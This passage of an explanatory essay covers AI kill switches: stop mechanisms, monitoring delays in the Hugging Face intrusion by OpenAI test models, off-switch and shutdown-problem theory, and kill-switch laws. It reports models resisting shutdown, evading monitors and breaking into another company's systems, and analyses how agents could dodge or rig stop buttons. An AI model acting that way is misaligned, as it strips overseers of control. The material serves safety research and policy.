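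Software also needs a safe state. An agent moving customer records may have deleted them from the old database before writing them to the new one, and killing the agent then would lose the records. It would be better to let it finish or undo the current step and then revoke its access, which resembles a category 1 stop. An agent that is breaking into somebody's computer should lose access at once. A pause that leaves an agent's credentials valid resembles a category 2 stop, which is suitable for changing tasks but not for emergencies.

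A wider stop catches more copies of the system but also does more damage. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares disconnecting one chip with disconnecting a whole data centre. It advises identifying the least disruptive action that will end the incident, who controls that action, and how to verify that it worked. These steps take time. A command can cross a network in milliseconds, but if another company runs the servers, finding the right person there might take hours.

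McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations, so organisations need a plan for one. For instance, a hospital that uses an agent to book appointments would need staff who still know how to book them by hand. Without them, managers may take longer to decide to shut the agent down.

### Switching off one system or all of them

Researchers disagreed in September 2026 about whether AI could have a kill switch. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, who calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" because a company that controls the servers can unplug a cable. He thinks local action could have been enough for the incidents so far, but describes a global cut-off as almost impossible.

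Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, considers the AI kill switch more an aspiration than a reality. He suggests designing every data-centre chip to stop working unless it receives a keep-alive message from the authorities every minute. The Center for a New American Security made a similar proposal in 2024 for chips that need a valid licence to run. Scribner reports that versions of the technology exist, but that the center thinks they need to be made harder to bypass.

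Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School describes "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, rather than a single switch, and says companies must decide in advance how to respond. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute also finds it reductive to talk about one switch for so many interconnected technologies.

These views are mostly compatible because they concern different parts of the problem. Vermeer is right that halting a known program on a known server is easy, but unplugging the cable is only the last part of stop time. Kahana and Baker both stress better monitoring, which shortens detection. The views conflict mainly on whether a global stop is achievable. Nitzberg's proposal answers Vermeer's doubts most directly, because a signal in every chip would stop rogue copies without anyone having to find them first.

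The proposal would work only if nearly every chip capable of running the system needed the signal to keep running. Chips already in use that don't need it could run for years. False stops would also be expensive. If each chip wrongly missed one message in a million, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 144 false stops a day. Waiting for several missed messages before stopping would solve that, as it did for the robot. It wouldn't help if the authority's own transmitter failed, because every chip would then stop at once, including those that hospitals depend on. If those chips were exempt, a rogue system could run on them to avoid being stopped.

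Vermeer also doubts that companies would use a switch if they had one, since stopping a system costs them money and may put them behind competitors. Nitzberg adds that people may have to decide before they have all the information. A keep-alive signal doesn't remove either difficulty, because someone still has to choose to stop sending it.

### When detection takes a week

OpenAI models under internal test began intruding into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, around 10 to 11 July 2026, but OpenAI's own alert came only on 19 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Fortune (2026) dates the end of the attack to 13 July, six days before that alert, so even an off switch that worked instantly once the alert came would have been too late for Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security team had already stopped the activity on its side, as OpenAI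 (2026) acknowledged.

OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to an alarm. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitoring of models during training and testing. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

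This rule works somewhat like a keep-alive signal. The activity should stop if the staff are unsure or divided, so nobody has to argue for interrupting an expensive training run. That partly addresses Vermeer's worry about incentives, although the people who judge the alarm work for the company that pays for the pause. The rule also still depends on someone carrying it out, though OpenAI eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

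The 30-minute limit covers only the decision to stop. OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring flagging a concern, so the two steps together could take an hour. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed, according to Fortune. Spread over four or five days, that is about 150 to 180 actions an hour. A stop within an hour might therefore interrupt a long intrusion, but it would come too late if one of those actions had already deleted a database.

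People can't respond to an incident until the monitors detect it. Suppose the monitors detect nine incidents in ten and people stop those within an hour, while the tenth runs for eight days. The average stop time is then about 20 hours. Cutting the response from an hour to a minute would reduce that average by less than an hour, but detecting 19 incidents in 20 would nearly halve it.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but the company had already used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors, so a test on an unfamiliar incident would be better evidence. Scribner reports a harder test by Anthropic with 40 specially designed simulated attacks. Across ten trials, Anthropic's monitors missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing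 power, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

### Matching the stop to the grade

The person's position determines which parts of stop time a machine has to handle. When nobody is watching, detection and decision have to be automatic.

| Place of the person | Stop for the robot | Stop for a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A button that halts an approved hole halfway | A way to interrupt an approved action and undo it |
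| On the loop | The same button within reach, a speed that leaves time to react, and an enabling switch in case the operator leaves | A session stop, and a pause when nobody answers an alarm |
| Out of the loop, link working | An on-board sensor stop and a keep-alive signal | Automatic shutdown, with credentials that expire unless someone renews them |
| Out of the loop, no link | An independent on-board stop, with limits on time and distance set before departure | A sealed-off computer, a time limit and no credentials for outside services |

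The first row covers levels up to 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder. Level 6 belongs in the second row only if the operator receives the robot's messages. From level 7 upwards, the level alone doesn't determine the row, because a robot that acts and then reports may or may not have someone watching it. The desert robot needs the fourth row's equipment before it sets off, even if it spends most of the day in sight.

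Reach determines how fast and reliable the stop must be. A robot that only measures temperature could use a slow keep-alive signal at any grade of autonomy. A drill near people needs a fast stop even if a person approves every hole. If there is a cable nearby, the owner has to keep the drill away from it or detect it from a distance.

### Testing a stop

Pressing the button once in the workshop shows only that the wiring works. A useful test measures the whole stop time under realistic conditions, with the robot on its steepest permitted slope and its drill in hard rock. The tester should time each of the four delays and check that the robot ends up in a safe state.

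The slowest stops matter more than the average. If 59 randomly timed tests all finish within the time limit, the owner can be 95% confident that at least 95% of stops under those conditions will too. That standard is reasonable if a late stop would ruin soil, but much too weak if the robot works beside people.

Keep-alive signals need their own test, in which the owner switches off the transmitter without warning the operator. A company running a fleet of software agents could plant a harmless agent that tries to open a forbidden file, then measure the time until every service refuses its requests. The evidence should come from the services rather than a control panel, which may show an agent as stopped while a copy is still running.

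People need practice too, and Western Australia's code recommends both desk-top tests and emergency drills involving everyone on site. In New South Wales, the Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) recommends routine checks that critical controls still work, and notes that mine operators must report any machine that fails to stop. Reports of AI agents that fail to stop would also be valuable, because real failures include combinations that no tester thought of.

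All of these tests assume that the system behaves the same way in a drill as in an emergency. A capable AI system might detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

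## Whether the system would let itself be switched off

A stop button can fail because it is broken or, on a machine that plans, because the machine has found a way round it. A robot that always chooses whatever yields the most samples will tend to avoid being switched off, even if it has no fear of death, because it can't collect samples while it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues repeat Stuart Russell's version of this point, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016).

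In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) want a corrigible system not to resist being switched off, not to deceive its programmers, to repair a broken stop button or at least report it, and to build only systems that people can also stop. A system penalised for blocking its stop button would still gain by staying on, so it would have a reason to look for ways of avoiding shutdown that the penalty doesn't cover.

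It is less clear how common such reasons are. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that a system may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that staying on can serve one goal while harming another. He also criticises a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar for assuming that training puts no limits on behaviour in new situations. Under that assumption, a robot that had learned to obey its stop command in the quarry would be no more likely to obey it in the desert than one that had never learned to. Real models, however, usually apply what they have learned to similar cases. Turner and colleagues argued that most possible reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a fact about most reward functions is little evidence of how a particular agent will behave.

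### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that tries to do whatever is most valuable to a person but isn't sure what that is. Let U be the value to the operator of drilling a particular hole. The robot has three options:

- **Act.** It drills without giving the operator a chance to stop it, which is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible.
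- **Switch itself off.** This is worth 0.
- **Defer.** It proposes the hole and leaves the switch working. If the operator permits the hole only when U is positive, this is worth E[max(U, 0)].

max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average is never less than E[U] or 0. Deferring is therefore never worse than the other options, and it is better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

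Suppose drilling is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3:

Acting: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

Deferring: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot gains 6 by leaving the switch alone, because the operator blocks the hole when it would have lost 20. The robot gains only because her decision depends on whether the hole is good. A random power cut from lightning would give the robot no information about the hole, so the robot would have no reason to allow it.

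Now suppose the operator makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the hole is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This is better than acting only while e is below 6/13, or about 46%.

Whether the robot should defer also depends on which errors the operator makes. Deferring to an operator who approves everything is never worse than acting, since the robot does what it would have done anyway. An operator who wrongly refuses good holes gives the robot a reason to bypass her. If she misses 86% of the bad holes, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, deferring stops being worthwhile once she also refuses about 12% of the good ones. Waiting can also make deferring worse. If driving back into radio range lowered the desert robot's payoff by more than 6, it would do better to drill without asking, even with a perfect operator.

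The incentive to defer shrinks as the robot becomes more certain that the hole is good:

| Chance that the hole is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfect operator | Gain from deferring | Error rate at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 6 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is certain what to do has nothing to gain by deferring to a person, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to act alone. People sometimes want this, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But the robot's certainty may be unjustified. If its map leaves out a cable, it may be 99% sure that it should make a hole that would cut the cable. It would then have almost no reason to ask a person first, in the situation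 where asking matters most.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing which holes to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of options the robot has.

The robot also has to be uncertain about what its owner values, not just about how to achieve a fixed goal. Soares and colleagues had already raised this objection in 2015, using the example of a system built to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist being switched off by people who wanted it to stop drugging everyone. Similarly, if a maker defined value to the owner as metres drilled, the robot could be unsure which rock is softest and still learn nothing relevant from the owner's attempt to stop it.

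The game covers a single decision, and the operator's choice is the robot's only source of further information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines cases where the operator and the robot each have private information. It warns that the model's payoffs may not capture everything the operator cares about, so a robot that avoids shutdown to maximise them could still be doing something the operator would object to.

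### Learning from interruptions

A robot can learn by trial and error to avoid being switched off, without reasoning about people. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for working outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only meant to keep it dry.

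Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions during learning don't have this effect in the long run. It ends up choosing as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether an agent has this property depends on its learning rule. Two common rules keep an estimate of how good each action is and adjust it after every step towards a target:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × the value of the *best* next action
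- Sarsa: reward + γ × the value of the next action *actually taken*

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the prospecting robot can drive to a rich patch beside a road, where drilling is worth 10, or to a poorer patch worth 6. Half the time it reaches the road, the operator forces it to turn back, which is worth 0. If we ignore γ, Q-learning values the trip to the road at 10, because drilling is still the best next action even when the operator prevents it. Sarsa includes the forced retreats and values the trip at 5, which is less than 6, so it learns to avoid the road. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by making it update its values using the action the robot would have chosen instead of the one the operator imposed.

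The guarantee holds only if the robot keeps trying every action so that it can learn, which means it must sometimes ignore a stop command, though less often over time. Under one schedule that meets this condition, the robot could still ignore the command about 7% of the time after a million steps, which would be acceptable in a simulator but not near people.

A safely interruptible robot also doesn't prepare for interruptions. If the quarry switches it off at 2:00 every morning, it may still start a hole at 1:55. Orseau and Armstrong think such scheduled stops may need a completely different solution. They also leave open whether all learning methods, including policy search, can be made safely interruptible as easily. Policy search includes much of the reinforcement learning used on language models.

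### Paying the system to be indifferent

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A very intelligent AI could take control of the detonator or the guard. He suggested making the AI indifferent to whether the detonator went off, so that it would gain nothing by interfering.

In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the robot receives its normal score, N, if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it receives a score for shutting down properly, S, plus a compensation payment, f:

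f = E[N if nobody presses] − E[S if somebody presses]

If the robot expects a utility of 7 from carrying on and 2 from shutting down, f adds 5 to shutting down, so both outcomes are worth 7. Without f, the robot would have a reason to block the button. If shutting down were worth 12 instead, it would have a reason to get somebody to press the button, perhaps by doing damage. Soares and colleagues proved that a robot with the right f shuts down on command and won't give up any utility, however little, just to change the chance of a press.

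Under this method, the robot still has no reason to make sure that people can stop the machines it builds. If it can save a minute by leaving the stop command out of the software it writes for a second drill, it will, because the method compensates it for any penalty it would face at shutdown.

The robot may also try to "manage the news" by arranging for the button to be pressed when things go badly. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. But if it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, its expected score without a press is 10, because the button stays unpressed only after heads. The score added to compensate for a press then gives it 10 after tails as well. A prospecting robot might likewise rig its button to be pressed whenever it drilled an empty hole.

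Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about what would have happened if no one had pressed the button might fix the coin problem. They saw no easy way to stop the robot from neglecting the machines it builds. They say Armstrong's own version avoids that neglect but makes the robot act as if it had false beliefs, so it may take bad gambles.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, argues that the difficulty extends well beyond one payment scheme. He proves three theorems from conditions that look harmless, such as that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Roughly, they say:

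- An agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
- An agent that distinguishes between many outcomes, as a useful one must, will usually have a preference about whether it is shut down.
- A patient agent will sometimes sacrifice something now to influence the button later. The more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice.

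To see why preferences about shutdown are so common, suppose a robot can collect from 0 to 5 samples on either a short day or a long day, and always prefers more samples when the days are the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short day with a long one. If three samples on a short day tie with two on a long day, they must be better than one on a long day and worse than three on a long day. Each short-day result can therefore tie with at most one long-day result, so at most six pairs are ties and the robot has a preference in at least 30.

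A patient robot can be willing to give up a lot to avoid being switched off. If it would rather have 101 samples tomorrow than 50 today, it might give up all 50 to prevent a shutdown tonight, assuming it values a day with no samples at least as much as a day switched off. A less patient robot would give up fewer, but it would also be less useful for long projects.

Thornley doubts that training a robot to dislike tampering with its shutdown button would give real assurance. The robot might learn not to cover the button but still hide behind a ridge or send the operator a misleading picture. Even a general dislike of tampering might be too weak to prevent it when the robot finds an unusually rich vein.

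Thorstad objects that Thornley's first theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. He argues that a request to stop is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and that an agent that respects people's wishes will also care about whether it obeyed. Thornley thinks developers may fail to create agents that always do what people want, but in Thorstad's view this does not come close to showing that an agent would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. His reply is reasonable for existential risk, which is his subject, but less reassuring for a pipeline owner, because a robot that obeys most of the time can still burst a pipe.

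### Incomplete preferences

An agent can avoid the theorems' conclusions only by violating at least one of their conditions. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving up *completeness*, the condition that if an agent lacks a preference between two options, any slight improvement to one will make the agent prefer it. Thornley defines preference purely by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other. For example, someone violates completeness if they choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still do so after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they always choose mint with chips over plain mint.

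Thornley would train an agent to have preferences only between courses of events in which it shuts down after the same length of time. Trainers would do this by lowering its reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. Such an agent needn't resist shutdown at random, because in practice resisting only changes the odds of an early or late shutdown, and Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, the agent won't give up anything to change those odds. The table adapts his example to samples.

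| | If stopped early | If stopped late | Expected samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 sample (90% chance) | 3 samples (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 samples (10% chance) | 2 samples (90% chance) | 1.8 |

A robot that maximises the expected number of samples it collects will resist shutdown. Thornley's robot compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each length of time it might run. For both lengths, it collects one more sample by allowing shutdown than by resisting, so it allows shutdown.

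The main attraction is that this works for almost any goal, including a bad one, as long as resisting costs something. It nearly always does, if only time and energy. Thornley also answers several objections:

- **An agent might block its button by accident**, for instance by building a factory on top of it. He recommends providing several ways to shut it down.
- **An agent might build helpers that resist.** Exact copies would share its neutrality, and training a different kind of helper would be harder and easier to notice.
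- **Traders could exploit incomplete preferences** through a series of deals that leaves the agent worse off, so it might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that it could instead make a plan and stick to it.
- **Surviving an attempt to resist could be evidence of power**, which might make resisting look worthwhile. He expects such an agent to spend very little on resisting, and so rarely to succeed.

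The reply about helpers is probably the weakest, because an agent capable enough to worry about may also be good at training other agents.

Thorstad questions whether Thornley's kind of agent would be useful. In one example, an agent collects coins in a grid and can extend the game by pressing a button. An ordinary agent extends it to collect more coins. Thornley's agent chooses at random between the short and long games, however many coins the long game offers. A prospecting robot of this kind might not spend ten seconds avoiding a rockfall if its training treated being crushed as just another shutdown. Thornley argues that the agent isn't reasoning badly, because it has no preference for the longer game, but consistent reasoning wouldn't prevent the owner from losing the robot.

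Thornley reports that the training worked in simple agents, which is encouraging but doesn't show how the training would work in a robot that plans for weeks. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining incomplete preferences with the uncertainty about human wishes that the off-switch game relies on.

### Resistance in language models

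Leading language models have resisted shutdown in various artificial tests. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* counts these results as early experimental support for the theory. Researchers disagree about whether the results show a drive to survive or just conflicting instructions. Thorstad leans towards the second explanation. He says that the models had been told to finish a task, and that clearer instructions about stopping removed most of the resistance, or all of it in some follow-up work. However, at least one model sometimes resisted even after very explicit instructions, so ambiguity may not fully explain the resistance.

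The two explanations overlap, because an instruction to finish a task can give a system a reason to stay on. In both cases the operator's immediate problem is that the drill is still turning, but the explanations suggest different remedies. If the instructions conflict, the developer can state that a stop command overrides everything else, but better wording won't be enough if the system has learned a goal that outweighs its instructions.

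### Equal grades and unequal risks

Two robots with the same permitted autonomy can carry very different risks. Suppose both may choose sites and drill while an operator watches with a remote stop. One hole in 1,000 is dangerous, the operator notices every dangerous hole, and each robot ignores 1% of stop commands in ordinary tests. If the first robot's failures are random, a dangerous hole goes ahead about once in 100,000 holes. If the second robot ignores commands whenever the ore is rich, and the dangerous holes are all in rich ore, a dangerous hole goes ahead once in 1,000 holes, which is a hundred times as often.

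None of the four ways of grading autonomy would reveal this difference. Ladders, profiles and roles describe how people and the machine are meant to share the work, not whether the machine would let itself be stopped. Even at Feng and colleagues' level 5, where the user's only control is the off switch, an agent gets the same grade whether or not it would interfere with that switch. Measurements of unaided work are little help in judging corrigibility either, because they mostly cover periods when nobody is trying to stop the system.

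A buyer would therefore need a separate entry for corrigibility, based on tests in which stopping would interfere with the robot's task. The tester could stop it one hole short of its target, or just after it finds rich ore. Another test would offer it two routes to the same patch, one within radio range and a slightly longer one out of range behind the ridge. A robot that repeatedly took the longer route, with no better ore or easier ground to explain it, would be taking extra time to stay out of range.

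Passing a shutdown test is weaker evidence than failing one, since a capable system might recognise the test and behave differently. Where the evidence is poor, the owner should rely on a stop that the robot can't influence, and keep the robot where that stop can reach it.

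## Whether the duty to have a kill switch should depend on the grade

When a pipe bursts, the pipeline company and the neighbours may bear much of the loss, so the AI system's owner may have too little reason to fit a reliable kill switch. Lawmakers may therefore decide to require one. They then need a *trigger*, the test for which systems the duty covers. It could be based on the grade of autonomy, the system's capability, the size of the company behind it, or the setting in which it works.

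Lawmakers also have to decide when somebody must use the switch. The duty to use it can begin when there are signs of harm, but the duty to have one must begin earlier, because nobody can fit a switch to a robot that is already drilling into a pipe.

### The EU AI Act

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", but the Act has no scale for those levels. A drilling robot that waits for approval before each hole and one that drills all week by itself could both count as AI systems.

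Under the EU AI Act, the duty to have a kill switch depends on whether a system is *high-risk*. Most high-risk systems either serve a purpose on the Act's list, such as screening job applicants, or act as safety components in regulated products. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, in proportion to the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Autonomy therefore affects how much oversight a high-risk system needs, but it doesn't make a system high-risk.

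The mention of a safe state is useful, because a button that only cuts the power might not meet the requirement. The lack of an official scale of autonomy is more of a problem. Suppose a maker says its robot has little autonomy because an operator approves each hole. An inspector who has watched the operator approve holes without looking has no official scale to use to dispute this.

These duties don't apply yet, because an amending law postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The amending law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of purposes and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, negotiators wanted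 the necessary technical standards to be ready first.

Choosing where to drill for copper isn't on the list of purposes. Software that detects people near the drill and stops it might count as a safety component, so the Act could require human oversight of the robot's people detector but not of its site selection. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) treats machinery as a special case under the amendments, so even the detector might come under machinery rules instead. EU machinery law has long required most machines to have an emergency stop, regardless of their autonomy, unless a stop would not reduce the risk.

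### Weapons and the operator's role

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, comes closer to basing duties on a grade. It sorts weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets:

- A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.
- An *autonomous* weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further intervention.
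- An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon does the same, but an operator can step in and end the engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

The directive normally requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but doesn't require this for semi-autonomous ones. It also exempts some supervised weapons, such as those that defend crewed bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. So whether a weapon needs this approval depends on its job as well as on the operator's role.

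The directive's nearest equivalent to a kill switch applies at every grade. Every weapon it covers must finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. A duty to have a switch also couldn't begin at the supervised category, because a weapon counts as supervised only if an operator can already stop it.

In November 2026 governments at the UN agreed to begin drafting international rules for autonomous weapons.

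By analogy, the quarry robot is supervised, and the desert robot is semi-autonomous as long as it waits for approval of each hole. The 2012 version of the directive also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from choosing new targets when communications failed. A similar rule for the desert robot would stop it from choosing new holes to drill behind the ridge.

### The US AI Kill Switch Act

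The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill before the US House of Representatives, would create a duty that depends on money instead of autonomy. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026.

The bill covers AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices. The duty applies only to companies that offer such technology to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A chatbot that only answers questions could meet these definitions, which the Department of Homeland Security would revise every year.

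Each covered company would need four technical abilities:

1. stop the system from running for anyone (the bill's term is "stop inference")
2. end users' access to it
3. suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
4. shut the system down

The department would also have to consider graduated measures, so that a small risk doesn't have to lead to a full shutdown. The mildest is throttling, which means slowing the system or limiting its users or computing power. Stronger measures are disabling one capability, suspending the system and shutting it down. The department could also have dependent services move to a backup or an earlier version, which might keep a hospital's appointments running. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the bill as establishing this framework, but the bill itself only requires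 the department to consider it.

The department could order a company to act once a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Unintended behaviour also counts if it kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime.

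The fines would be up to $2 million a day for violations and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. A company that earned $500 million a year from its AI would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would be ruinous. One that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the fine for a while than to switch off its main product.

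### Whether the bill would cover the cases behind it

Lieu's office cites the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason for the bill. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that the agent involved combined a GPT model with one that OpenAI had not yet released, and that it was in an internal evaluation at the time. It is doubtful that the bill would cover an internal model under evaluation.

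The requirement to offer "such technology" to third parties can be read in two ways. If the phrase refers to each model separately, the bill doesn't cover an unreleased model, because nobody else can use it and it earns nothing. If it refers to a company's large models as a group, OpenAI's public products would bring the company under the bill, and the duty could extend to its internal models. Neither reading would cover a trading firm that built a huge model purely for its own use.

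The other difficulty is that an event during "red-teaming or other structured testing" is not a covered incident. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the exclusion ended when the agent got out. OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The exclusion affects only incident reports and shutdown orders, so a covered company would still need the four abilities while testing a model.

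Even on the broadest reading, the bill might not have helped Hugging Face. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, so its report would have been due by 3 August, three weeks after the attack ended. The main problem in that case was slow detection, and the bill doesn't require companies to monitor their models.

Lieu's office cites a second case. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way round one model's safeguards. According to Roll Call, Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Lieu's office calls the restriction an awkward use of export law. But the government might have to use export law again in a similar case, because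 a weakness that researchers find and report is not obviously a covered incident under the bill. The model has neither resisted anyone nor caused the damage needed to qualify.

Two small changes would fix much of this. The bill could cover models that a company uses only internally, and it could state that a test ends as soon as the system affects anything outside the test environment.

### Proposals from Anthropic and the UK

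In an interview that the BBC published on 14 September 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark asked whether lawmakers should require companies to have a kill switch and whether a third party should be able to verify it (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Jack Clark*). He presented this as a question for society and did not say what should trigger the requirement. He also said that most AI labs already have ways to switch off their systems. If so, verifying the switches would make more difference than requiring them. An outside body that issued autonomy certificates could test the switch at the same time.

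Anthropic has also drafted a US bill on when the government may intervene. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports that officials could issue a "blocking order" only if a model put at least 50 people at risk of imminent death or serious harm, or risked at least $1 billion of property damage. The first threshold is five times the one for deaths in Lieu's bill, and the second is ten times the one for damage. But Anthropic's draft would let officials act on a risk, whereas Lieu's thresholds apply only after the deaths or losses have happened.

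UK Members of Parliament and peers have proposed emergency powers through a cybersecurity bill. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would let a minister shut down a data centre or its AI systems if AI contributed, "through autonomous or non-autonomous means", to a security breach or failure that posed a catastrophic risk. Covering both is sensible for an emergency power, since a hospital that loses its computers is in the same trouble whether an agent acted alone or a criminal directed it. The proposal would also require data centres to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises. Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

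The UK government rejected the idea of a kill switch in September. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told the BBC that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that such a switch would do little to protect people from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

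Their argument is strong when a dangerous model runs abroad. It is much weaker when the model runs in a British data centre and is attacking British hospitals, because turning off the data centre would end at least that part of the attack. The argument doesn't apply to a quarry robot, whose stop control works regardless of what anyone builds in California.

The government has since moved towards more regulation, but not towards requiring a kill switch. On 12 October it announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) that it would explore protections for essential services against AI that evades human oversight. It then tabled a clause with powers to inspect AI companies and require them to test their models. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) explains that a developer could fall under the clause if an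 energy company or data centre relied on its model. The clause would therefore apply based on where a model is used rather than its grade of autonomy. Smith objects that the powers are very broad and could delay British access to new models. She cites research that companies had already delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK, compared with the US.

### Each rule applied to the prospecting robot

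| Rule | Trigger | Result for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk purpose or product | Might cover the people detector from August 2028, but probably not site selection |
| Directive 3000.09, by analogy | Operator's role | Extra review if the robot picks its own holes, and limits on time and area in any case |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million of computing power and $500 million of revenue | Would not cover a small robot maker, but could cover an AI company that rents it a large model |
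| Anthropic's draft bill | 50 people or $1 billion at risk | An ordinary drilling accident would be too small |
| Sobel's amendment | Catastrophic risk from a computer breach or failure | An ordinary drilling accident would not count |

The AI rules in the table would do little to protect the person most likely to get hurt, someone standing beside the quarry robot's drill. Ordinary machinery law protects that person better, and its requirements don't depend on how autonomous the drill is.

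If the robot runs on a rented model in a data centre, the US bill would let the AI company cut off its access. But unlike Article 14, the bill doesn't require the robot to be left in a safe state, and it may not be in one if it suddenly loses its planning software while its drill bit is half a metre down. The desert robot would need a copy of the model on board to work behind the ridge, and a switch in the data centre wouldn't reach that copy.

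### Arguments for each trigger

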